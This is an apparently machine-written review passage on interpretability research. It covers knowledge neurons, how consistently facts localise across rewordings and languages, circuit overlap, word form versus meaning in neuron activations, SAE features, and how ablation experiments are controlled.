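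Missed neurons have a much smaller effect. If a fact has ten neurons and each list has only a 20% chance of including each one, nine lists without false positives would still score about 0.65. A score of 0.03 therefore requires many neurons that appear for only one wording, whether or not there is also a stable core.

Attribution gives the same result every time for the same prompt, and a high score means that the neuron affects the answer to that wording, so these one-off neurons are not measurement noise in the usual sense. But the threshold exaggerates small differences, because it includes a neuron with 21% of the highest score and excludes one with 19%. Chen and colleagues varied the cutoff for calling a fact consistent from 0.04 to 0.80 and found inconsistent facts throughout, but this changes only which facts count as consistent, not their consistency scores. Varying the attribution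 threshold would show how much those scores depend on it.

A measure of noise like Wilam's, taken from prompts with the same wording, would also help. Without it, we don't know how much of the disagreement between lists comes from the rewording.

Niu and colleagues have a measure that avoids thresholds. They take the attribution scores of all neurons on each of $n$ prompts, scale each list of scores to length one, and put the lists side by side in a matrix. If $\sigma_1$ is the matrix's largest singular value, the similarity is

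$$R^2 = \frac{\sigma_1^2 - 1}{n-1}$$

$R^2$ is 1 when all the lists are proportional and 0 when they are all at right angles. If every pair of lists has the same cosine similarity, $R^2$ equals that cosine. For several relations in BERT, $R^2$ was between 0.37 and 0.68. The full patterns of attribution were therefore moderately similar, much more so than a consistency score of 0.05 would suggest. The difference between models may explain part of this gap, since Niu and colleagues measured BERT and the lowest consistency scores are for LLaMA3-8B.

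### Erasing a fact under one wording

Chen and colleagues also tested whether the neurons for one wording of a question affect the model's answers to other wordings. They set the weights of these neurons to zero and checked whether the model could still answer the original question, its rewordings and unrelated questions.

| Model | Type of fact | Erased for the original wording | Erased for the rewordings |
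|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Consistent | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| GPT-2 | Inconsistent | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| LLaMA2-7B | Consistent | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| LLaMA2-7B | Inconsistent | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| LLaMA3-8B | Consistent | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| LLaMA3-8B | Inconsistent | 0.34 | 0.04 |

In LLaMA3-8B, erasing a consistent fact also worked on its rewordings at a rate of 0.30, about as often as on the original wording. For inconsistent facts, the rate on rewordings was 0.04. False positives cannot easily explain this. If every list contained the same core of important neurons plus some irrelevant ones, erasing any list would remove the core and damage every wording. So the neurons with the largest effect on one wording must have much less effect on the others, at least for facts with low scores.

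Erasing the neurons for all the wordings together raised the rate for inconsistent facts in LLaMA3-8B to 0.40, but it also damaged the model. The share of unrelated questions for which the model kept its answer fell from 0.90 to 0.50. Perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts ordinary text less well, rose by 105%, compared with 18% for consistent facts. Chen and colleagues conclude that an inconsistent fact has no fixed set of neurons. But general damage to the model may account for part of the 0.40. Erasing an equal number of random neurons would have shown how much.

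### Do the neurons belong to the query?

Chen and colleagues propose an alternative called query localization, in which neurons are tied to a particular query rather than to the fact, and attention selects which neurons the model uses. For example, two questions with the answer "Beijing" might each have their own neurons for producing it. When the model is given the first question, attention would activate the first group of neurons and leave the second group's activation low.

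To test the link between queries and neurons, they suppressed or amplified several groups of neurons. Changing a wording's own neurons had a large effect on its answer. For inconsistent facts, changing the neurons of the other wordings had much less effect, and changing only the neurons shared by all the other wordings had the least. This last result is nearly guaranteed, because a fact whose relaxed score is below 0.1 will seldom have any neuron that appears on every list, so there was often little or nothing to suppress.

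To test the role of attention, researchers weakened the positions that receive the most attention. The neurons associated with the prompt's wording became less active and the right answer became less likely, while random neurons and the neurons for other wordings changed little. But this would happen in any transformer, because only attention can carry the name "Ireland" to the position where the answer appears. The experiment therefore does not show whether attention selects among groups of neurons or only carries information as usual.

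They then used their idea to choose better neurons for editing. For each neuron, they computed its average score $\mu$ over all the wordings and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of those scores, and ranked neurons by

$$0.7\mu - 0.3\sigma$$

A neuron that scores 0.6 on each of three wordings gets a combined value of 0.42. One that scores 1.8 on the first wording and zero on the others has the same average but a combined value of only 0.17. In LLaMA3-8B, erasing the neurons with the highest combined values removed inconsistent facts under rewordings at a rate of 0.30, compared with 0.04 for neurons identified from a single wording. Erasing the highest-value neurons raised perplexity by only 9% and preserved 88% of unrelated answers.

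Chen and colleagues take this as support for query localization, but it is also evidence against the strong version of their claim. Even an inconsistent fact seems to have a modest group of neurons that matters to many wordings, and averaging over wordings finds it, as the superposition account predicts. Context-dependent neurons better explain the poor transfer from one wording to another, and superposition and context dependence may well coexist. The 0.30 may also be too optimistic, because the researchers selected and tested the neurons on the same wordings. A fairer test would select neurons using half of the wordings and erase them for the other half.

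### What knowledge neurons express

A neuron that the search finds across many wordings does not necessarily represent knowledge. Niu and colleagues applied the search to grammar, using pairs of sentences such as "Carl cures those horses" and the ungrammatical "Carl cures that horses". They placed each of 283 combinations of a determiner ("this", "that", "these" or "those") and a noun in 1,000 different sentences. In BERT, the search found the same neuron for every combination with "these" or "those" and for none with "this" or "that". It found another neuron for most of the singular combinations and none of the plural ones.

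This result is unusually stable across contexts and extends to words the search did not use. Setting the plural neuron to zero lowered the probability of "two", "both" and "several" before plural nouns and raised the probability of most singular determiners.

But the neuron does not follow the grammatical rule exactly. Setting it to zero also lowered the probability of "scattered", which can precede a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting", but more often precedes a plural one. Niu and colleagues found smaller shifts for "any", "all" and "unified", which also tend to precede plural nouns. They conclude that such neurons express which words tend to occur together, and they make the same argument about facts. In their view, the neurons for Ireland's capital raise the probability of "Dublin" after certain words without storing the fact that Dublin is the capital.

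The effect on BERT's choices was also small. In one set of sentence pairs, BERT preferred the grammatical form in 100% of pairs before the change and 94.8% after it, the largest drop among the four sets reported. The neurons clearly affect the probabilities, but other parts of the model usually determine which form BERT prefers.

Niu and colleagues also tested rewordings that replace the subject with a synonym. They used an editing method called ROME, which changes the weights of an MLP block instead of switching off neurons, to make GPT-2 XL recommend a lawyer for a toothache. The edited model still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". The edit had changed what the model produces after "toothache" but had not reached the same fact under another name. Rewordings that keep the subject's name, as ParaRel's do, would not reveal this failure. (Translated facts are a more demanding test, because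 they change nearly every word.)

### Circuits for reworded tasks

More recent studies test whether rewordings of the same fact use the same circuit. A circuit is a subset of the connections, called edges, between a model's attention heads and MLP blocks that is enough to perform some task. Each MLP block counts as one component, so two prompts can use the same circuit but activate different neurons within it. These studies therefore provide only indirect evidence about neurons, but they have better controls for rewording than the earlier ones.

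Mildly rewording a prompt seems to have little effect on the circuit a model uses. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examines models that rate text on a scale. One rewording changed "On a scale of 1 to 5, how grammatically acceptable is this sentence?" to "Rate the grammatical acceptability of this sentence on a scale from 1 to 5." For a rewording of this kind, on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the circuits for the two wordings in Qwen2.5-7B overlapped by 74.9%. Circuits from two halves of the data with the same wording overlapped by 65% to 70%, and chance was below 5%, so the rewording changed the circuit no more than a new sample of data did. Renaming the labels in the prompt as well had a larger effect, with an overlap of 39% to 56% in one comparison, depending on circuit size.

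Larger changes in wording can produce almost entirely different circuits. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) took 1,000 prompts from several templates for one task and identified the circuit for each prompt separately. One task was to continue a phrase with a singular or plural verb. In GPT-2 small, the templates for this task formed two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within a group but shared almost no edges across groups. Circuits also depended on the template in Pythia-160M. Wu and colleagues argue that it may be impossible to find a complete circuit for a task, because the number of possible templates is unlimited.

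These templates differ in the position of the relevant noun as well as in wording. After "The book from the shelves", the verb has to agree with the first noun, so the model must bring information forward from an earlier position. After "The books that the author", the verb has to agree with the last noun, which is right next to it. It is therefore not surprising that the circuits differ. Results were less extreme for templates that varied only the surrounding code. In small code models that had to close a string with the right quotation mark, circuits from different templates had an average overlap of about 0.37, compared with about 0.03 by chance. The overlap was slightly lower, at 0.21 to 0.34, in models with mostly zero weights, although Wu and colleagues had hoped these models would reuse one circuit for all templates.

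A model may perform the same computation even when the circuits found for it overlap little. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a task in which the model copies a repeated sequence, varying only how common the tokens were in the training data. The circuits for rare and common tokens looked different but were largely interchangeable. In every model except the smallest, the edges shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches with equally common tokens also gave different circuits, so some of the variation came from the search. To check that their tests could detect a real difference in computation, they trained small models to switch between copying and recalling a memorised answer, and the tests distinguished the two.

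A list of knowledge neurons could vary in the same way, if several small groups of neurons can each support the same answer. Researchers can check this by applying the circuit or neurons found with one wording to another, as Chen and colleagues did when they erased facts. For example, Wu and colleagues took the circuit for "The senators like to watch television shows and" and used it on a prompt that begins "The teachers the". The full model gave the intended verb form a probability 0.12 higher than the other form, but with the borrowed circuit the other form was 0.22 higher. The reverse transfer worked fairly well, reducing the intended form's lead only from 0.35 to 0.26.

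*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found failures of this kind in a larger model, and they were not closely related to how much the circuits overlapped. Circuits for different variants of a task had average edge overlaps of 0.30 to 0.66. On one variant in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the variant's own circuit reproduced 93% of the model's behaviour. A second variant's circuit reproduced only 39%, although it overlapped the first circuit more (0.46) than a third variant's circuit did (0.40), which reproduced 63%.

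## Shared words, shared meanings and translations

Rewordings of a fact usually keep its key words, such as "Ireland" and "capital", so the neurons they share may respond to those words rather than to the fact. To distinguish the two, a researcher needs pairs of prompts that use the same word with different meanings, and pairs that express the same meaning in different words. Ait Hou and Hwa compared both kinds of pair in nine language models.

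### Four kinds of sentence pair

Their design crosses two choices: whether the two sentences use the same word, and whether the words mean the same thing.

| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | "bank" and "bank", both meaning a lender | "bank" as a lender and "bank" as a riverside |
| Different word | "bank" and a synonym for the lender | "bank" and an unrelated word, such as "kick" |

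The sentences come from SemCor, a collection in which people labeled each word with its sense in WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. Ait Hou and Hwa chose 407 nouns and verbs with two clearly different senses and at least five sentences for each. They recorded the MLP neuron activations at the chosen word in each sentence, then computed the cosine similarity between the activations for each pair of sentences they compared.

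To compare the influence of word and meaning, they defined the lexical contribution ratio:

$$R_{\text{lex}} = \frac{M_{\text{word}} - M_{\text{meaning}}}{M_{\text{both}} - M_{\text{neither}}}$$

Each $M$ is the average similarity of pairs that share only the word, only the meaning, both, or neither. Suppose the similarity is 0.40 for two senses of "bank", 0.20 for "bank" and a synonym, 0.50 for two sentences about lenders called "bank", and 0.10 for "bank" and an unrelated word. The ratio is 0.20/0.40, or 0.5. Sharing the word adds 0.30 and sharing the meaning adds 0.10, so the word accounts for 75% of the total rise.

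If the contributions of the word and the meaning are additive, the word's share of the rise is $(1 + R_{\text{lex}})/2$, so a ratio of zero means that the two contribute equally.

In all nine models, from BERT with 110 million parameters to LLaMA-2-70B, prompts that shared only a word had more similar activations than prompts that shared only a meaning. In LLaMA-2-70B, the average similarity was 0.117 for one word used with two meanings and 0.076 for synonyms. The word contributed about 72% of the rise in similarity and the meaning about 28%.

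The same figures imply a cosine similarity of about 0.14 when two sentences share both the word and its meaning, compared with about 0.05 when they share neither. So even sentences that share both produce very different activation patterns in the largest model. A few of the 28,672 neurons in each layer could still respond reliably to "bank", because so few would hardly affect the cosine.

These estimates are rough because they assume that the contributions are additive. Ait Hou and Hwa found departures from additivity of less than 0.04 in every model. But the total rise in LLaMA-2-70B is only about 0.09, so a departure of 0.03 would change the shares considerably.

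The word's influence weakens with depth. In GPT-2, the ratio falls from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, which lowers the word's share from 87% to about 65%. In LLaMA-2-13B it falls from 0.91 to 0.25. The ratio stayed above zero in every layer of every model, and the word also came out ahead in a repeat with Wikipedia sentences for 20 nouns. (Wilam's low overlap between the two roles of "for" doesn't conflict with this, because he subtracts the response to the token itself.)

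### How much comes from the token

Two sentences containing "bank" start from the same token vector at that word, whatever the word means, so some of the similarity is present before the first layer. Ait Hou and Hwa argue that the model adds to this similarity. They calculated the ratio for the raw token vectors of eight models, and in the six left-to-right models it was higher in the first layer's neurons than in the token vectors.

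In GPT-2, the ratio is above the token-vector baseline only in the first layer, and only slightly (0.735 compared with 0.713). It falls to 0.629 in the second layer and stays below the baseline after that. In BERT and ELECTRA, which read text in both directions, even the first layer is below the baseline. The baselines range from 0.71 to 0.89 across the eight models and exceed most of the ratios inside them. The simpler explanation is that word form dominates the starting vectors and its influence gradually weakens through the layers. Either way, someone searching for concept neurons would have the same problem, because many of the neurons would respond to the word "bank".

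The choice of token position probably also raises the ratios, because a left-to-right model often processes the word before any clue to its meaning. However, the ratio did not correlate significantly with the word's position in the sentence. BERT and ELECTRA use context from the whole sentence, and their activations were also more similar for a shared word than for a shared meaning. BERT's ratio falls to 0.21 in its last layer, not far below GPT-2's 0.29, so missing context can explain only part of the effect.

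A third problem is that WordNet synonyms are seldom exact. They can differ in tone, grammar and the words that usually surround them, and each difference lowers the similarity that Ait Hou and Hwa attribute to meaning. Only 251 of the 407 words had a synonym with enough sentences, although the others showed a similar gap between their two senses.

Digits and number words are much closer synonyms, since "17" and "seventeen" mean the same thing. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, gave 17 models the numbers from 1 to 40 in both forms. They looked for neurons that respond most to some intermediate number, and correlated each neuron's activations on the digits with its activations on the words. In the Llama, Phi and Mistral models, the average correlation was between 0.59 and 0.70, compared with 0.30 to 0.51 for random neurons. In Qwen3-14B it was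 0.01. So some neurons respond to a number in both forms, but how well they do so varies greatly between models.

### Neurons that separate two senses

Ait Hou and Hwa also scored individual neurons by Cohen's d between their activations on the two senses of a word. They call a neuron sense-selective if d is above 2, and sense-blind if it is fairly active and d is below 0.5. Fewer than 1% of neurons per layer were sense-selective in GPT-2, GPT-2 Medium, BERT and ELECTRA.

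Some of these neurons may have passed by chance. If activations follow a bell curve, about 1.3% of neurons with no preference would have a d above 2 with five sentences per sense, the smallest number allowed, and about 0.03% would with ten, which is close to the average.

The model can represent meaning even though few of its neurons are sense-selective. A classifier using a random group of neurons identified the sense correctly 69% of the time, compared with 91% for sense-selective neurons and 42% for sense-blind ones. The last two figures are unsurprising, because Ait Hou and Hwa had sorted the neurons by how well they separate the senses. The 69% is more informative because it suggests that many neurons each carry a little information about the meaning, as the superposition account predicts.

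They tried to avoid this circularity by also selecting neurons without using the sense labels. These "form detectors" respond to one word at a steady level and less to other words. In GPT-2, 67% of them were sense-blind and only 0.1% were sense-selective. But requiring a steady level nearly guarantees this result. Suppose a neuron outputs 2 when "bank" means a lender and 0 when it means a riverside. If the two senses are equally common, the neuron's average and standard deviation are both 1, so its consistency score is zero and it cannot rank as a form detector.

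### Removing and editing these neurons

Ait Hou and Hwa tested whether the two groups have different effects by replacing each group's activations with their averages and measuring the change in perplexity. They used 53 words in GPT-2, with 142 neurons in each group.

| Neurons replaced | Change on sentences with sense A | Change on sentences with sense B |
|---|---|---|
| Selective for sense A | +0.55 | −0.10 |
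| Selective for sense B | +0.10 | +2.62 |
| Sense-blind | −0.07 | +0.17 |
| Random | −0.64 | −0.32 |

The neurons for sense B had a clear and specific effect. The evidence for sense A is much weaker, because replacing random neurons changed perplexity slightly more than replacing the sense A neurons did, although in the opposite direction. Ait Hou and Hwa report that sense-selective neurons were 6.6 times as specific as sense-blind ones, but this figure averages the two senses and comes mostly from sense B. The advantage also shrinks with model size. In models with up to 345 million parameters, replacing sense-selective neurons changed the output probabilities 3 to 5 times as much as replacing the other groups did. At 12 to 13 billion parameters, the factor was only 1.2 to 2.1.

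Sense-selective neurons brought small practical gains. On a test of 20 nouns, a classifier using the most selective quarter of GPT-2's neurons identified the sense with 89.8% accuracy, compared with 88.3% using all neurons. The sense-blind neurons still reached 83.6%, though some of that accuracy may come from guessing the more common sense. The researchers also used ROME to change what the model predicts for one sense of a word. Limiting the edit to sense-selective neurons raised its selectivity score from 0.519 to 0.540, a statistically significant improvement (p = 0.002). However, edits to either group of neurons still affected the other sense.

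Another experiment tried to remove word form from the activations. For each of 62 words, Ait Hou and Hwa subtracted the average activations on a synonym from those on the word, then found the main directions among the 62 differences. Removing 20 directions, less than 1% of the dimensions, shrank the gap between shared words and shared meanings in GPT-2 from 0.119 to 0.047. Removing 50 reversed it. They conclude that word form occupies a compact part of the activation space. But 62 differences cannot span more than 62 dimensions, so removing 50 was bound to erase most of what distinguished these words from their synonyms. The published details also conflict, because similarity reportedly rose for shared words and fell for synonyms, which would widen the gap.

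### Features that blend senses

Researchers often use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to deal with polysemantic neurons. An SAE is a second network trained to express a model's activations as a sum of a few features, ideally with one meaning each. If superposition were the only cause of polysemantic neurons, a good SAE should separate the two senses of "bank".

Ait Hou and Hwa found that 18% to 36% of the sparse autoencoder (SAE) features active for a given word responded about equally to both of its senses, depending on the layer and the model. An SAE with 128,000 features was no better at separating the senses than one with 32,000. These percentages cover only the features active for the word, not all of an SAE's features.

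Some of these features may be unrelated to word form. The paper's main example responds about equally to both senses of 232 words, including "foot", "church" and "dance", and fires on 47.5% of all inputs. Ait Hou and Hwa say it encodes lexical form, but a feature for the form of "church" should not fire on "dance". This feature looks more like neuron 5 in the rain example, which is active on almost everything and so cannot distinguish the senses of any word.

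The same ambiguity affects neurons. Among pairs of inputs that activated a neuron flagged as polysemantic, about 57% shared a word, but this test used only words with several meanings. When Ait Hou and Hwa corrected the usual polysemanticity score for word form, only 6.5% to 10.4% of the flagged neurons in GPT-2 were no longer flagged. They call this a conservative estimate, but the paper gives much stronger evidence that word form inflates measures of overlap than that it explains most polysemantic neurons.

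### Neurons active in every language

Translation separates meaning from form more thoroughly than synonyms do, because it changes nearly every word. In the early study *Sharing Matters*, Wang, Haddow and colleagues (2024) gave the multilingual model BLOOMZ-7B the same prompts in up to ten languages. They counted a neuron as active if its activation at the last token was above zero, and sorted neurons by how many translations of a prompt activated them.

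On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, 9.85% of neurons were active in every language, 10.30% in several but not all, and 3.12% in exactly one. The remaining 76.73% were inactive in all of them. Between half and four-fifths of the neurons active in a typical language were active in all the others too, depending on how many languages the partly shared neurons covered.

Setting the fully shared neurons to zero cut accuracy in German from 41.8% to 3.5%, while setting a random 15% of neurons to zero left it at 41.8%. The shared neurons are clearly important, but probably not because they represent the meaning of the sentences. The task has three possible answers, so guessing would score about 33%. At 3.5%, the model had probably stopped giving usable answers, as models did without their keystone neurons.

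The last token may also account for some of the sharing. The prompt for this task ends in a question mark, which most of the languages share. When the prompt asked for a country's capital and ended in a word such as "is", fewer neurons were active across all the languages.

Wang and colleagues also found that almost no neuron stayed in the same category across all the examples of a task. This test is strict, since a neuron fails it with one exception among hundreds of examples. Still, the result means that whether a neuron is "shared" or "specific" depends on the prompt, so a list of such neurons made from one set of translations may not suit another.

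### Neurons for a language, or for its script

Other researchers look for neurons that respond to a language itself, whatever the text means. Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, describe the usual method, which Tang and colleagues introduced in 2024. For each neuron $i$, it measures the share $p_{i,z}$ of tokens in language $z$ on which the neuron is active, rescales these shares so that they add up to 1, and computes their entropy:

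$$H_i = -\sum_z q_{i,z} \log q_{i,z}, \qquad q_{i,z} = \frac{p_{i,z}}{\sum_{z'} p_{i,z'}}$$

A low entropy means the neuron is active mainly in a few languages. With four languages, a neuron that is active on 60% of French tokens and 2% of tokens in each of the others has an entropy of 0.40. If it is active on 60% of tokens in each of the four, its entropy is 1.39, the maximum.

The neurons that this method finds can steer the language a model writes in. But Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) found in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* that many of them respond to a language mainly in its usual script. They converted text in languages such as Hindi and Chinese to the Latin alphabet, then selected each language's neurons again. In Llama-3.2-1B, the new and original sets for a language typically had a Jaccard similarity below 0.3, and the new set barely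 overlapped with the neurons for English. Shuffling the words within each sentence had much less effect, often leaving an overlap above 0.7 for languages with distinctive scripts.

This test somewhat exaggerates the role of script because models rarely see Hindi or Chinese in Latin letters, so the converted text is unfamiliar as well as in a different script. Serbian allows a fairer comparison because people write it in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets.

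Whether a neuron counts as specific to a language also depends on the measure. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) compares the full range of activations in each language, because entropy can miss language-specific neurons. For example, a neuron that is active equally often in French and German but much more strongly in French would have high entropy, so it could be missed. Wu and colleagues ranked neurons in two ways before removing the ones for Chinese or English. When they ranked by estimated effect on the model's predictions, removing the Chinese neurons damaged Chinese more than English in all 17 models, but removing the English neurons clearly damaged English more in only five. When they ranked by activation in nine models, both removals did more damage to the matching language in seven.

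Neurons for meaning could still be shared across languages. A model processing Spanish text needs to represent the text's language, and it may do so with some neurons while others respond to the same concepts in every language. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports many language-specific neurons spread throughout a model, none of which controls the output language by itself.

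### Concepts and facts in translation

In *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, Riemenschneider and Frank (2025) searched for neurons that respond to the same concept in different languages. They took Wikipedia sentences for 200 word senses, such as "house" and "earthquake", and machine-translated them into other languages. For each concept and language, they ranked the MLP neurons of BLOOM-560M, a small multilingual model, by average precision and kept the top 500.

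Any two languages shared about 83 out of 500 of these neurons. The model has about 98,000 MLP neurons, so two random selections of 500 would share only two or three. Still, five-sixths of the list changes with the language. The sentences are translations of one another, so differences in content can't explain this change, but translation errors and near-ties at the cutoff may explain some of it.

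Most of the sharing was in the middle layers. The first layers also contained many concept neurons, but different ones for each language, as one would expect of neurons that respond to particular words. Languages with the same script tended to share more neurons, but Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu had similar concept neurons despite their different scripts.

The two researchers then fixed the 500 neurons for a concept in Spanish at their typical values and let the model write without a prompt. Early in training, fixing the neurons for "earthquake" produced Spanish text about earthquakes. By the end of training, it mostly produced English text, still about earthquakes. This suggests the neurons had come to represent the concept without the language. The switch to English is weaker evidence for this, because a model with no prompt may start in English anyway.

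*Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2023) applied a version of the attribution search for knowledge neurons to factual questions in English and Chinese. It called the neurons selected in both languages "language-independent knowledge neurons". These neurons are defined as the overlap between the two languages, so their existence does not show that most of a fact's neurons are shared.

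To test the shared neurons, the researchers suppressed or amplified them and divided the change in the fact's probability by the change for an unrelated fact. Higher scores mean more selective edits. They compared three choices of neurons in multilingual versions of BERT and GPT:

| Model and test language | Shared neurons | Neurons from the other language | Both languages' neurons in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
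| m-BERT, English | 2.36 | 2.14 | 3.80 |
| m-GPT, English | 2.54 | 2.40 | 4.29 |
| m-BERT, Chinese | 7.18 | 2.29 | 4.09 |
| m-GPT, Chinese | 8.87 | 2.35 | 3.65 |

Editing the shared neurons worked much better than editing the other language's neurons for Chinese, but hardly better for English. For English, editing the neurons of both languages in turn worked better still, a result the paper's discussion omits. The shared neurons were mostly in the last one or two layers, whereas the shared concept neurons in BLOOM were in the middle layers. The attribution search measures effects on the answer's probability, so it may favour layers close to the output.

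Some concepts vary between languages. *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) selected neurons for social bias in four languages and found that pairs of languages shared between 6.6% and 30.6% of them. Different types of bias shared more, between 11.4% and 80.8%. The low overlap between languages may partly reflect cultural differences in the stereotypes themselves.

### Features shared across languages

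SAE features also overlap across languages. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) took 300 sentences in English, Russian and both Serbian scripts, with a reworded version of each, and recorded which SAE features were active at the final token in Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google. Using both Serbian scripts let Karne vary the script without changing anything else.

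| What differs between the two sentences | Average Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|
| Script (Serbian Cyrillic and Serbian Latin) | 0.73 |
| Wording (two English versions) | 0.63 |
| Language (Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic) | 0.50 |
| Script, wording and language (English and reworded Russian) | 0.39 |
| Meaning as well (English and an unrelated Russian sentence) | 0.13 |

The last two rows give the best evidence in this section that meaning itself affects which units are active. In both rows, the sentences being compared differ in language, script and wording, and most presumably end in a full stop. Sharing a meaning raises the overlap from 0.13 to 0.39. Translations keep some surface details, such as digits, but those are unlikely to account for the whole difference. In the lower-middle layers, the overlap for translations reached 0.57.

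Single features were less reliable than these averages suggest. Karne selected features that fired on a sentence in both English and Russian and had labels describing its content. In a late layer, these features failed to fire on 7% of the reworded English sentences, 26% of the sentences in Serbian Latin and 35% in Serbian Cyrillic. For example, a feature labelled "political leaders" fired on three versions of a sentence about the Chinese leader Hu but not on the Serbian Cyrillic one. The selection favours English and Russian, so it exaggerates the gap between those languages and Serbian. It does not explain the gap between the two Serbian versions, because it favours neither script and their text is otherwise identical. A monitor built on such features could therefore miss content written in a less common script.

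A feature that appears in many languages may also have little to do with meaning. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined features that were active in at least four of six languages just before a model answered a problem. The most consistent ones responded to punctuation before the answer, to words such as "is" that introduce it, and to the start of a new step. These features reflect the structure of a solution and would be the same whatever the problem was about.

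### Programming languages

Unlike translations between human languages, equivalent programs in different programming languages often use the same words for the same purpose, such as `if`, `for` and `while`. A neuron that responds to a loop in both Java and C# may therefore be responding to the keyword, to the loop itself, or to both.

Kargaran and colleagues applied the entropy method to 11 programming languages and English. In Llama 3.1 8B, switching off a language's neurons usually damaged that language more than others. The damage was not clearly specific for C# and Java, whose internal vectors were also the most similar to those of other languages. In CodeLlama 7B, whose later training was mostly on code, only English had neurons with a clearly specific effect. The neurons exclusive to one programming language were mostly in the top layers, where the model selects its next token.

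*Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (2025) likewise found both language-specific neurons and universal ones that code models need in any language. It places shared concepts in the middle layers. Neither result shows whether the shared neurons respond to what code means or to how it is written. The parallel programs that Kargaran and colleagues used to compare languages had the same variable names and, in most cases, the same comments. A better test would compare languages that express the same operation with different symbols, or rename the variables in one program of each pair.

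### Why translations seem to share more than synonyms

The translation results don't contradict Ait Hou and Hwa, who also found that sharing a meaning makes activations more similar. Their claim is that sharing a word has a larger effect. Most translation studies cannot test that claim because they have no pairs with the same words and different meanings. They also take their measurements in different places:

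| Study and model | Where it reads activations | Overlap for the same meaning | Comparison level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ait Hou and Hwa, LLaMA-2-70B | At the word | Cosine 0.076 | About 0.05 for unrelated words |
| Riemenschneider and Frank, BLOOM-560M | Highest value in the sentence | 17% of top 500 neurons | 0.5% by chance |
| Karne, Gemma-3-27B | At the final token | Jaccard 0.39 | 0.13 for unrelated sentences |

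The token position at which activations are read probably matters most. At the word itself, the residual stream still contains a strong trace of the token. By the end of the sentence, the model has combined information from all the words, and the final token is often the same in every version. Translations also share the meaning of a whole sentence, whereas two sentences with synonyms may share only one concept.

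Averaging also makes a difference. Ait Hou and Hwa compared individual sentences, so differences in the rest of each sentence lowered the similarity. Riemenschneider and Frank selected neurons using hundreds of sentences per concept, which averages out much of that variation. A concept can therefore have neurons that recur across languages even if any two sentences about it produce quite different activation patterns.

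Words that are spelled the same in two languages but have different meanings could help separate the effects of form and meaning. For example, "pie" means "foot" in Spanish. A researcher could compare the English "pie" with the Spanish "pie", which share only their form, and the English "foot" with the Spanish "pie", which share only their meaning. If the studies' results differ because they read activations at different positions, the first pair should have more similar activations than the second at the word itself, and less similar activations at the end of the sentence.

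## Changing a concept's neurons and watching the output

A neuron that activates on mentions of rain in every wording and language may still have no effect on the model's output, for example because another neuron cancels its contribution. To find out, a researcher has to change the neuron's activation while the model is running and see whether the output changes.

Some selective neurons seem to contribute nothing. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) identifies neurons that respond to the role a phrase plays in a sentence, such as the agent (who did it) or the location (where it happened). Removing the neurons for location or manner barely changed how well the models recognised those roles. Removing the agent neurons made two small models slightly worse at recognising agents but made two larger ones better, in one case by 14.4%. The researchers trained the models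 further after the removal, so the models could have relearned some of what they lost.

A neuron can also affect the output when its activation is close to zero. In a gated MLP, Swish turns any negative gate input into a number between −0.28 and 0, so the neuron's activation is usually small and a search for high activations will miss it. In *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) set only these negative gate inputs to zero, in the 1% of neurons in each layer whose gate inputs were distributed least like a bell curve. This sharply reduced the ability of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

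### Removing, boosting and steering

Ablation tests whether the model needs a neuron. Boosting sets the neuron to a high value, which tests whether it can make the model write about the concept when the prompt doesn't call for it. Steering tests the same thing by changing many activations at once. Ablation and boosting can give different results for the same neuron, such as a rain neuron that other neurons can replace. Ablating it may have no effect, but boosting it may still make the model write about rain.

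The result of an ablation also depends on the replacement value. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) argues against using zero, because a neuron may never output zero in normal use, and an unnatural value can harm the model for reasons unrelated to the neuron's function. It instead replaces each activation with the neuron's value from another run of the model.

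An experiment in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) shows how much this choice matters. Yavuz gave Qwen3-0.6B ten questions about capital cities, each with two possible answers. For each question, he selected the 12 MLP neurons whose removal most weakened the model's preference for the right answer. Setting all 12 to zero reduced that preference by 27%, while setting 12 random neurons to zero hardly changed it. The selected neurons also had nearly the same effect on ten new questions, so by the usual standards they appear to be neurons for capitals.

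But when Yavuz replaced the neurons' activations with values from other capital questions, the model's preference hardly changed. The activations had a typical size of 2.53 and typically varied by only 0.12 between questions. Zeroing the neurons had therefore removed a nearly constant signal that the model depended on, rather than anything about Paris. The neurons might still represent capitals in general, since all the replacement values came from questions about capitals. Replacing the activations with values from questions on another subject would test that.

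### What to compare the change with

A large enough change to any part of a model will disrupt its output, so researchers need to compare the concept's neurons with random ones, ideally the same number from the same layers. Kong and colleagues added a stricter control that matches the rise in perplexity instead of the number of neurons. They had to change between 20% and 50% of the least unusual neurons, depending on the model, to raise perplexity as much as their selected 1% did. This left grammar largely intact. In Llama, a similar change raised the error rate on tests of science, reading and common sense by about 11 percentage points, compared with 4 for the selected neurons. The selected neurons therefore matter more for grammar than for the model's other abilities.

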